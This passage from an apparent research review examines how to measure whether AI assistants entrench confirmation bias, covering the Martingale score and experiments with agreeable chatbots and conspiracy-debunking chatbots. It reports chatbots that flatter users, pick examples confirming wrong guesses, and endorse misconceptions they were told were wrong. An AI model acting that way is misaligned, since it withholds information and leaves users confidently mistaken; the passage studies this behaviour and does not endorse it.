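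By this test, Recchia and colleagues' participants had some ability to tell when the model was right. They moved towards its answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Participants who read arguments for both sides also did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, a benefit that didn't show in their overall accuracy.

A person's accuracy matters both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, because someone who rejected everything the AI said would catch all of its mistakes. The AI's answer during the conversation may also differ from the one researchers recorded beforehand. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20, the model argued for the right answer, so the participants may simply have believed it. In 40 others, participants got the model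 to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it said, or both.

Unaided performance, how well a person does on comparable tasks after the AI system is taken away, is the most direct test of whether they have learned anything. Since people also improve with practice, it needs a comparison group that works without the AI:

unaided gain = (after − before, for people who had the AI) − (after − before, for people who did not)

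Suppose people score 55% at first, 71% with an assistant and 58% on new questions without it. If a comparison group goes from 55% to 60% by practising alone, the assistant group's unaided gain of 3 points is 2 points smaller than the comparison group's, so it is not evidence that the assistant has a lasting benefit.

This measure works only if the new questions are comparable to the old ones. If they cover the same facts, people can do well from memory without reasoning any better. The measure also misses skills that people use only with an assistant, such as recognising when its confident answers are poorly supported.

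### Measures of disagreement and reading

Researchers interested in polarisation often measure whether people who lean in opposite directions end up closer together:

change in gap = |average of group A − average of group B| after − the same gap before

Two groups can move closer together while becoming less accurate. Suppose supporters of a claim start at 80% and opponents at 30%, and both end at 20%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to zero, but if the claim is true, the average Brier score worsens from 0.27 to 0.64. A gap can also shrink without anyone learning anything. People picked for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, because their first answers were extreme partly by chance.

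A growing gap is equally hard to interpret. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst accepts Benoît and Dubra's argument that perfectly rational people may keep disagreeing or move apart on the same evidence. But Dorst thinks standard rational models can't explain why we can often predict which way people's beliefs will move. The Martingale score, described below, measures this predictability.

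For biased search, researchers can count what people read:

share of opposing sources = opposing sources read ÷ (opposing + agreeing sources read)

If a person reads six articles that agree with them and two that disagree, opposing articles make up 25% of their reading. Whether that share is low depends on what was available. If only one in ten available articles disagreed with them, they sought out opposing views. The right share also depends on quality, since reading more opposing sources doesn't help if those sources are unreliable.

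The information people seek out affects what they believe. In the experiments reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people who sought out positively slanted information formed more positive beliefs, and held them with more confidence than beliefs based on less biased and more accurate information. But measuring the share of opposing sources people consult doesn't test how they interpret what they read.

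### The Martingale score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of belief entrenchment, which is when beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned. Using it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The measure was designed for language models, but it can also be calculated for anyone who states a probability before and after receiving help.

The idea comes from a property of Bayesian reasoning. If people expect to be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. A Bayesian's belief can rise or fall, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average zero. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%. After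 the first toss it goes to 50% or to zero, with equal chances, so the average is still 25%. A sequence of values with this property is called a martingale.

It follows that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a Bayesian's next change of mind from their current belief. The Martingale score *M* tests this by fitting a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = *M* × prior + constant + error

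The slope is

*M* = sum of [(change − average change) × (prior − average prior)] ÷ sum of (prior − average prior)²

Suppose four people give a claim probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, talk to an assistant, and then give 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The average prior is 0.5 and the average change is zero.

| Prior | Posterior | Change | Prior − average | Change × (prior − average) | (Prior − average)² |
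|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | | | 0.070 | 0.20 |

So *M* = 0.07 ÷ 0.20 = 0.35. For every 10 points higher a person started, the change in their belief was 3.5 points more positive. Doubters and believers both became more convinced of their initial views.

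*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses "sycophancy" to mean that AI responses systematically move people further towards what they already believe. A positive *M* among an assistant's users would be a sign of this. A negative *M* means that users' beliefs tended to move against their initial leaning.

### Using the Martingale score on people

People can score 0.35 without being biased. Suppose the four people's answers are typical of many answers to many questions, and claims rated at 20% turn out to be true 10% of the time, those at 40% 35% of the time, those at 60% 65% of the time, and those at 80% 90% of the time. In that case, the people were underconfident to begin with, and the assistant corrected them perfectly.

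*M* should be zero for good reasoners only if their priors were calibrated, and people's priors often aren't. Augenblick and Rabin therefore assume a prior that matches the true probability. Suppose people say either 90% or 10%, and the side they favour is right only 70% of the time. A good assistant shows them how uncertain the matter is, so those at 90% move down to 70% and those at 10% move up to 30%. The two groups' changes differ by −0.4 and their starting beliefs by 0.8, so *M* is −0.4 ÷ 0.8 = −0.5, while their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. When starting beliefs are overconfident, good help should therefore produce a negative *M*, and an *M* of zero would mean that the overconfidence had not been corrected.

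The choice of questions also affects *M*. Suppose everyone in a study considers the same true claim and sees one piece of evidence that triples the odds. Perfect Bayesians who start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% will finish at about 43%, 67%, 82% and 92%. The highest belief has the least room to rise, so *M* is −0.18. Rises and falls in belief cancel out only across many claims, some true and some false.

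A score near zero is also compatible with learning nothing. If nobody changes their mind, *M* is zero. Augenblick and Rabin point out that people who ignore a piece of evidence still pass tests of this kind, because their beliefs look just like those of a Bayesian who never saw it. People whose beliefs go up and down at random by equal amounts also pass. Only comparing their beliefs with the truth would show that either group had gained nothing.

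Imprecise answers push *M* down. Someone whose real belief is 60% may happen to say 70% the first time and will probably say something closer to 60% the next. High first answers then seem to fall and low ones to rise, even if nobody has learned anything. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, who used the score to study how language models choose experiments, worked out the size of the effect:

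measured *M* = (*c* − *σ*²) ÷ (*V* + *σ*²)

Here *V* is the variance of people's real priors, *c* is the covariance between real priors and real changes, and *σ*² is the variance of the random error in each report. Real priors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.05. If reports are typically off by 10 percentage points, *σ*² is 0.01, and a perfect Bayesian, for whom *c* is zero, would get an *M* of −0.17. A true score of 0.35 would shrink to 0.125, and one of 0.2 would shrink to 0.

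Akke and colleagues confirmed the bias by adding noise to the beliefs of a simulated ideal reasoner, which then scored −0.035 instead of zero. Their remedy is to use an earlier report of the same belief as well:

corrected *M* = covariance(change, earlier report) ÷ covariance(prior, earlier report)

The random error in the earlier report is unrelated to the errors in the later ones, so on average it has no effect. With this correction, the ideal reasoner scored 0.002. An experimenter could make the same correction with people by asking for their opinion twice before they use the assistant. But people remember what they said and like to be consistent. If they repeat their first answer, they repeat its error, and the correction fails.

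Even without noise, *M* can't distinguish confirmation bias from a general tendency to underreact to evidence. Suppose a calibrated person at 80% sees a test result that is three times as likely on one side of the question as on the other. They should move up to 92% or down to 57%, and end at 80% on average. If they multiply or divide the odds by two instead of three, they end at 81% on average, because they don't fall far enough when the result goes against them. *M* will then be slightly positive, even though they discount favourable and unfavourable results alike. If they overreact and use nine instead of three, they end at 74% on average and *M* will be negative.

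This matters because the same people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, as the title of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) indicates. An assistant that gave people better evidence could therefore raise their *M* without making them more biased.

Records of real forecasters suggest that entrenchment isn't always the main problem. Augenblick and Rabin used a related test that compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief *b*, and uncertainty is *b* × (1 − *b*). For a Bayesian with calibrated priors, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, because people should change their minds only as much as they learn. A person who goes from 80% to 60% and back has a movement of 0.08 but is just as uncertain as before. That can easily happen once, but people who do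 it all the time are reacting to things they learn little from.

The test covered more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have, which means their beliefs tended to drift back towards 50%. Careless reporting could cause some excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it. Forecasters whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the test seems to measure a lasting trait. People who volunteer for forecasting may be unusually willing to change their minds, and political loyalties could produce a different result.

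### Psychological tests of confirmation bias

He and colleagues relied on a statistical pattern rather than measuring confirmation bias directly with one of the classic tasks, partly because such tests are unreliable, for which they cited Berthet's review. A reliable test gives a person similar scores on different occasions or on different questions of the same kind. Psychologists often report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as a person's answers to the different questions agree more closely, and usually look for at least 0.7.

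Berthet found no study that had reported a reliable test of confirmation bias based on performance rather than self-description. One cause was that researchers often used a single question per task, which makes it impossible to check reliability. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies of individual differences in bias, found the same problem with the measures of many biases. Combining different tasks into one score hadn't helped much. An earlier set of 15 tasks on various biases had an alpha of only 0.48.

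Berthet then built a test of confirmation bias that came close to the usual standard for reliability, with an alpha of 0.68. In each of its four parts, 102 students had to find out whether a job candidate had a certain trait, such as extroversion, by choosing eight questions from a list of 20. Eight of the 20 assumed that the candidate had the trait, eight assumed the opposite and four were neutral. On average, 52% of the questions students chose assumed the trait, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random, and individual scores ran from 21% to 88%. So it is too strong to call every possible test unreliable, although the older ones were. A high score may not be a fault, however, because Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that asking about the trait in question is often a sensible way to test for it.

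A test of one part of confirmation bias also reveals little about the other parts. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people nine tasks covering search, the weighing of evidence and recall in three settings, one of them Wason's number task. Participants chose confirming options 69% of the time and disconfirming ones 48% of the time. But the average correlation between tasks was only 0.22, and reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.93. A model with three related but fairly separate biases, one for each mental process, fitted the scores best. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) describes results from the same design more optimistically, as a sign of a common factor "at least to some extent". On either reading, an experimenter needs a separate test for each process.

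A task can show clearly that people in general are biased and still be bad at identifying who is more biased, especially if nearly everyone makes the same mistake. In the nine-task study, searching in the number task produced the largest average bias but had a reliability of 0.75, while weighing evidence in a card task produced a bias a third as large with a reliability of 0.93. An experimenter can use a less reliable test to compare the averages of two large groups, but a company could not use it to tell individual users whether they had become less biased.

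### Questions without an agreed answer

Many of the questions people most need help with, such as whether the death penalty is just, have no answer that everyone accepts. Accuracy, Brier scores and log-odds can't be used for these questions. *M* can still be used, but He and colleagues' main evidence for it comes from forecasting, where language models with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. They didn't find that link for decisions on whether to accept academic papers, and suggest that the decisions were too inconsistent to serve as a standard. That leaves some doubt about *M* on moral and political questions, where there is even less to check it against.

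Uneven scrutiny can be measured without knowing who is right. As in the 1979 death penalty experiment, researchers can show people the same method with opposite results:

scrutiny gap = rating of the method when its result is welcome − rating when its result is unwelcome

If a reader rates a study 6 out of 10 when it supports their view and 3 when it doesn't, the gap is 3 points. An assistant that helps people interpret evidence should shrink this gap. It needn't fall to zero, because someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably suspect a hidden error in a study that contradicts it. The gap could also shrink because people became equally careless about both results.

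Researchers can also count how many of the important considerations a person takes into account. If experts list ten and a person mentions three before using an assistant and seven afterwards, their coverage has risen from 30% to 70%. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* used a similar count to train language models, which made them better at thinking of considerations but did not obviously improve their judgement. A person's coverage could likewise rise because they repeat the assistant's list without weighing anything on it.

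A third possible measure is consistency. Someone who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and a 50% chance of being false has made a mistake, whether or not the claim is true. But a conspiracy theory can be consistent, so this measure detects only some errors.

None of these measures can safely replace the others. In the same research on language models, training that improved one measure of truth-seeking failed to improve another, or made it worse, about half the time. People may differ from models, but the weak correlations between Teovanović and Berthet's tasks suggest that one measure can't replace another for people either.

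When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can often test people on parts of it that do. People may never settle whether the death penalty is just, but they can forecast whether a country's murder rate will be higher five years after abolition. They can make such forecasts before and after talking to an assistant, and researchers can calculate their Brier scores once the results are known.

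## Experiments with assistants that tend to agree

Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, an ordinary chatbot made people more confident in wrong answers. In the other, ordinary chatbots drew people away from their first inclinations and made them slightly more accurate, although most of the chatbots' arguments supported those inclinations. Earlier research on search shows that a question can already be slanted before an assistant replies.

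### Slanted questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, that tested whether people's beliefs slant the searches they type. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of search terms leaned one way, and these tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34, but only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm their belief.

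The researchers tested whether wording matters by telling people which term to search, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the term they had searched. The results pages caused this, because beliefs about caffeine did not differ when the researchers secretly showed everyone the same page regardless of search term. The search term also affected decisions. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who looked up the risks.

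ChatGPT, then using the older GPT-3.5 model, had a similar effect even though its answers acknowledged the opposing view. On petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two wordings moved beliefs apart by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.

People did little to correct for the slant themselves, and running a second search didn't help. Asking them beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs cut the difference between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. This fits the older finding that considering the opposite helps, though about half the difference remained. In a preliminary report, *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) found that neither using an AI nor getting guidance on how to write prompts significantly changed participants' bias.

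Changing the tool worked better. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give half of these people the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other half an answer of about the same length that covered several perspectives. The broader answers left people with a more positive view of ageing, and people rated both kinds equally useful and relevant. This is encouraging for designers, who might expect users to resent material they didn't ask for. But the study had no correct answer to compare beliefs with, so it can't show that the broader answers made people more accurate.

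Another of their studies, which is more informative about entrenchment, asked 751 people to rate the health effects of caffeine before and after a Google search, using either their own search term or a balanced one. A person's first rating predicted the second with a slope of 0.64 for those who used their own terms and 0.55 for those who used the balanced term. A Martingale score is this slope minus one, so the scores were about −0.36 and −0.45. Both groups tended to move away from their initial leaning, but people who used their own terms moved less. Random error in the ratings would lower both scores but wouldn't explain the difference between them. Slanted searching seems to have slowed learning without making people more extreme.

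### Chatting compared with searching

People might slant their questions more when they can write to a chatbot in full sentences. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this with 115 Americans. Each participant researched one of three controversial subjects: universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. Participants made at least three queries, wrote a short essay and then rated two new articles, one on each side.

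The researchers counted the queries that favoured a person's existing view, subtracted those that went against it and divided by the total number of queries. The result was 1% with the search engine, 15% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave sources. Since people asked three or four questions each, the difference is about half a question per person. The style of the messages may explain part of it. Search keywords leave little room for opinion, but a chatbot message can include it, as when one user began by calling American colleges overpriced and greedy.

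Attitudes hardly changed in any group, and essays leaned towards the writer's original view by 35% whichever system people had used. But when people read two new articles, chatbot users more strongly favoured the one that supported their view. On a five-point scale, they agreed with it by 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the one that opposed it, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. That is a large difference for a session of about 20 minutes, but most groups had fewer than 40 people, so the result needs replicating. The researchers also used a simple search engine they had built themselves, so people might have behaved differently with Google.

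In a second experiment, the researchers gave 148 new participants a chatbot biased either towards or against their view. They compared these participants with the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment, for a total of 223 people (the paper's introduction gives 213). The slant in people's questions was 43% with a chatbot that favoured their view, compared with 16% with the neutral chatbot. Their attitudes also became slightly more extreme, by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance. Because the neutral group came from the earlier experiment, this comparison is weaker than if the researchers had randomly assigned people to all the groups at the same time.

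The hostile chatbot reduced bias much less than the friendly one increased it. It made essays more balanced, but people's questions were still slanted by 12%, and their reactions to the new articles were not significantly more even. People also noticed its bias, but they didn't reliably notice that of the friendly chatbot, which they rated about as neutral as the balanced one.

Later work has mostly supported the finding about questions. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a diary study of people learning about everyday topics, ChatGPT users started with narrower questions than Google users. They asked for personally relevant details instead of an overview, and often continued an old conversation instead of starting a new one. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for live events. Those with only a chatbot took longer and made worse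 choices than those with ordinary filters, because they had to guess what was available and the chatbot's answers followed those guesses. People with both did as well as people with filters alone, so the problem was more the loss of an overview than the chatbot itself.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) argues that selective exposure once involved choosing which newspaper to read, but can now result from how a person words a prompt, possibly without their knowing it. Leung and Urminsky's 8% figure suggests the same. The wording can also mislead the AI. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), planting a wrong hypothesis before a search cut accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points.

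### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's number game in which a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 chose every new set of numbers, whereas Wason's students had proposed their own. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated the chance that they were right from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them only two more sets, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The rule was that all three numbers must be even.

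The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing examples (the default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

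People using the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths conclude that chatbots choose confirming examples even when not asked to. In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct but was told nothing about examples. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so it is not clear that praise was the problem.

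The default group probably ended up overconfident. The random group's confidence fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. Everyone began with the same three numbers, so the default group probably started at about the same level and finished above 60, yet only about one in seventeen of them had the right rule. People who saw random examples were much better calibrated even when they failed to find the rule, because they had learned that they didn't know it.

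Random examples worked better than examples chosen to contradict people. One likely reason is that a contradicting example can refute someone's guess without ruling out similar wrong rules. If someone guesses "goes up by two", the set 2, 8, 14 refutes the guess but still goes up in equal steps, so the person may move to another rule that is too narrow. A random set such as 10, 4, 26 also shows that the numbers don't have to increase or be equally spaced. A chatbot that must contradict people also has no useful example to show someone who has already guessed correctly.

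Some of the results are less firm than they appear in the table. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting examples, 8.4% against 14.1%, could easily be due to chance. The default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one, but the difference only just passed a lenient test for a difference in one direction. The strong evidence comes from comparing the default chatbot with the random group, which Batista and Griffiths had not planned in advance. They also call the default and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent, meaning that discovery rates differed by less than 11.9 points, a generous margin when both rates are below 10%.

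Dropout also differed between groups. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If baffled people gave up, the random group's discovery rate would be inflated. Dropout probably can't explain the main result, though. Even if a sixth of the group left and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times the default group's.

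The task took a typical participant 5.4 minutes, and participants had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths point out that political or social beliefs might be harder to shift, or that chatbots might be even more agreeable about them because developers train them to avoid giving offence.

### Agreeable help with a technical problem

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a small programming experiment that comes closer to everyday work. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates with basic training in machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models. Each model had four planted mistakes, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one model and a more corrective one for the other, in varying order, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and a separate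 AI with access to the solutions flagged the student's mistaken beliefs to both. The researchers instructed only the agreeable chatbot to go along with them.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the prediction model with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely among students, but each student used both chatbots, so differences in ability can't explain the gap.

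The students brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and followed their advice about equally often, but the quality of the advice they followed differed. Relying too much on the chatbot when it endorsed mistaken ideas took up 47% of the work with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student got code that confirmed their idea but was irrelevant, spent several exchanges trying to make it run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

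Bo and colleagues also asked students how sure they were of 12 statements about each model, before and after using the chatbot. The corrective chatbot reduced their confidence in things they had wrong, and the agreeable one did not. Neither made much difference to how many statements they got right. Correction didn't always reduce confidence, though. One student believed that a model was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new data). When the corrective chatbot explained that it was, the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

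Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and students rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some noticed a difference in the answers but blamed themselves for asking bad questions. Sharma and colleagues' participants also missed the bias of a friendly chatbot, so people may often be unable to tell when a chatbot tends to agree with them. Students who often used chatbots were less affected by the agreeable one, which may mean they had learned to discount agreement.

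The experiment probably overstates what an ordinary assistant would do. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their theories, because the two chatbots behaved much alike when students simply asked what was wrong with the code. Someone who wants an independent opinion may therefore do better to ask an open question before revealing a theory.

### Agreeable advice on decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger experiment, with 1,510 American adults and 30 decision tasks that other economists had already used. Some tasks had right answers, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on a person's values or taste for risk, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing between a savings account and shares. Each participant did ten tasks. After reading about each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot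 for about three minutes. The opening message to the chatbot included the person's leaning.

The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o, with instructions meant to make them resemble ordinary consumer products. They were clearly sycophantic. An AI rater, whose judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements, counted the arguments in each conversation and found 63% more for the person's leaning than against it. In all 30 tasks, the chatbots also agreed with people more than they disagreed.

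Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together. Without a chatbot, their average decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation, each side had moved about 0.11 towards the other, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimates suggested convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest sign of divergence was in how much people would pay for coffee, and even that could have been due to chance. Convergence was about equally strong in moral and non-moral tasks, and in tasks with and without a right answer.

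For example, one participant was leaning towards committing to a large number of counting jobs for pay. The chatbot was friendly throughout and praised the participant's plan to treat the counting as a game, but it also raised two points the participant had not mentioned. It calculated that 20 tables would earn $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes of work, and it warned several times that the job might become tedious. The participant committed to 10 jobs.

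Accuracy on the tasks with right answers improved by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. This makes it unlikely that the chatbots narrowed the gap merely by confusing people and making their choices more random. The improvement is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because some people may simply have copied the chatbot's numbers. Opposing sides converged more on these tasks when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the right answer, and the experiment didn't test participants on similar problems afterwards without help.

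Conlon and Schwardmann found that convergence was stronger when the chatbot stated more facts, but not when the conversation was longer or the chatbot asked more questions. This suggests that people learned something from the content, and extra time to think doesn't seem to account for the convergence. These patterns are only correlations, since nobody randomly assigned chatbots to state more or fewer facts.

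For a third of the tasks, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77% of the total, and the gap between people shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding sycophancy therefore removed most of the effect of the advice but didn't push people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

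Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that the default chatbot would move people's views further apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The experts had just read an explanation of sycophancy in the survey, which may have made them more pessimistic, but their answers show that the result was not obvious in advance.

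The conversations had only about nine messages, half of them from the chatbot, too few to test for the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. They cite Rathje and colleagues on politics and Cheng, Lee and colleagues on personal conflicts, both covered in a later section.

### Whether users want more agreement

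Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments did not prefer the extra-sycophantic chatbot to the default one. They rated conversations with it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect, although this difference could be random. If people had preferred the extra-sycophantic chatbot, companies would have a reason to make their products more sycophantic than the ones in these experiments.

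These differences are tiny, and they concern a choice between an agreeable chatbot and a very agreeable one. They don't show that people would choose an assistant less agreeable than today's. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of agreement that users like best.

To see whether their chatbots were typical, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models on the market in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the default chatbots in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the extra-sycophantic version. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

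People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits Bo and colleagues' finding that an agreeable chatbot harmed regular users less. This suggests that the people who use AI most are not the easiest to flatter. If they were, an average over all participants would understate the harm. Participants were also most eager to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less eager on moral ones.

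### Why the two 2026 studies differ

The number game gave people almost no information except the chatbot's examples. If both examples fitted a wrong guess, they had no way to discover the mistake. In the decision tasks, participants had read a full description of the problem, with the relevant prices or probabilities, before they spoke to the chatbot, so they could check its arguments against that description or ignore them. Most real questions fall between these two cases. Someone asking whether a rash is serious can see the rash, but may depend entirely on the assistant to know which diseases to consider.

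The chatbots also differed in how much of their information they could pass on. In the number game, the chatbot supplied examples while people worked out the rule themselves, so its information helped them only if it picked a revealing example. In the decision tasks, a chatbot could do the arithmetic, explain how an investment works or mention a risk, and more than a third of its arguments went against the person's leaning. An agreeable answer can contain useful information, as Conlon and Schwardmann assume in their model.

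An assistant that can give the right answer may still fail to correct the user. Bo and colleagues' agreeable chatbot had a description of each student's misconceptions and endorsed them anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic chatbots ran on the same models as the default ones but mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Sycophancy seems to do more harm when it keeps information from the user than when it only adds praise. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the amount of flattery did.

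The studies are hard to compare, mainly because only Conlon and Schwardmann had a group who worked without an AI. Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots with one another, so their results show that the default chatbot was much worse than one that gave random examples, but not that it was worse than no chatbot. Wason's students can't serve as the missing comparison group, because they had a different rule to find and could test as many sets as they liked.

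A different comparison could also have reversed the larger study's conclusion. If Conlon and Schwardmann had tested only their two kinds of chatbot, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and might reasonably have concluded that sycophancy polarises. Comparison with the no-chatbot group showed that the less sycophantic chatbot helped and the more sycophantic one made little difference. Bo and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation as the number game. The agreeable chatbot was far worse than the corrective one, but students working alone might have done no better than those using the agreeable one.

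The two studies' results are more similar for confidence, which rose with the default chatbot in both. In the decision tasks that had right answers, accuracy also rose, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. In the number game, nearly everyone who grew more confident was wrong. A control group that saw only 2, 4, 6 and guessed three times would show whether the default chatbot made people less likely to find the rule or only made them more confident in the wrong one.

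## Experiments in which an AI argues against a person's false belief

Researchers have also instructed chatbots to talk people out of beliefs that are probably false. These experiments have mostly targeted beliefs in conspiracy theories, which explain events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Many psychologists thought that people believe these theories to satisfy a need for certainty or control, and that evidence would therefore hardly affect them. If so, such beliefs are a hard test of whether an assistant can overcome confirmation bias.

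### Tailored arguments against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because the counter-evidence was too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who hold the same theory may rely on different evidence. A language model can respond to the particular reasons a person gives.

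The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

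Among people who discussed their theory with the AI, belief fell by about 20% in both experiments. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group.

The change also lasted, with ratings about the same ten days and two months later as right after the conversation. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved less, by about 6 points. Average belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories, most of which had not come up in the conversation, fell by 3.1 points, and 2.5 points of that fall remained after two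 months.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading, so people had good reason to move away from their false beliefs.

### Data errors and independent checks

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the study. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers say a corrected analysis gives results in the same direction and of similar size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice.

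Evidence from outside the original team makes it unlikely that the errors explain the main finding. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Their replication matters because most of the follow-up studies come from the original team, as Rand, Pennycook and Costello's own list, *Human-AI dialogue research*, shows.

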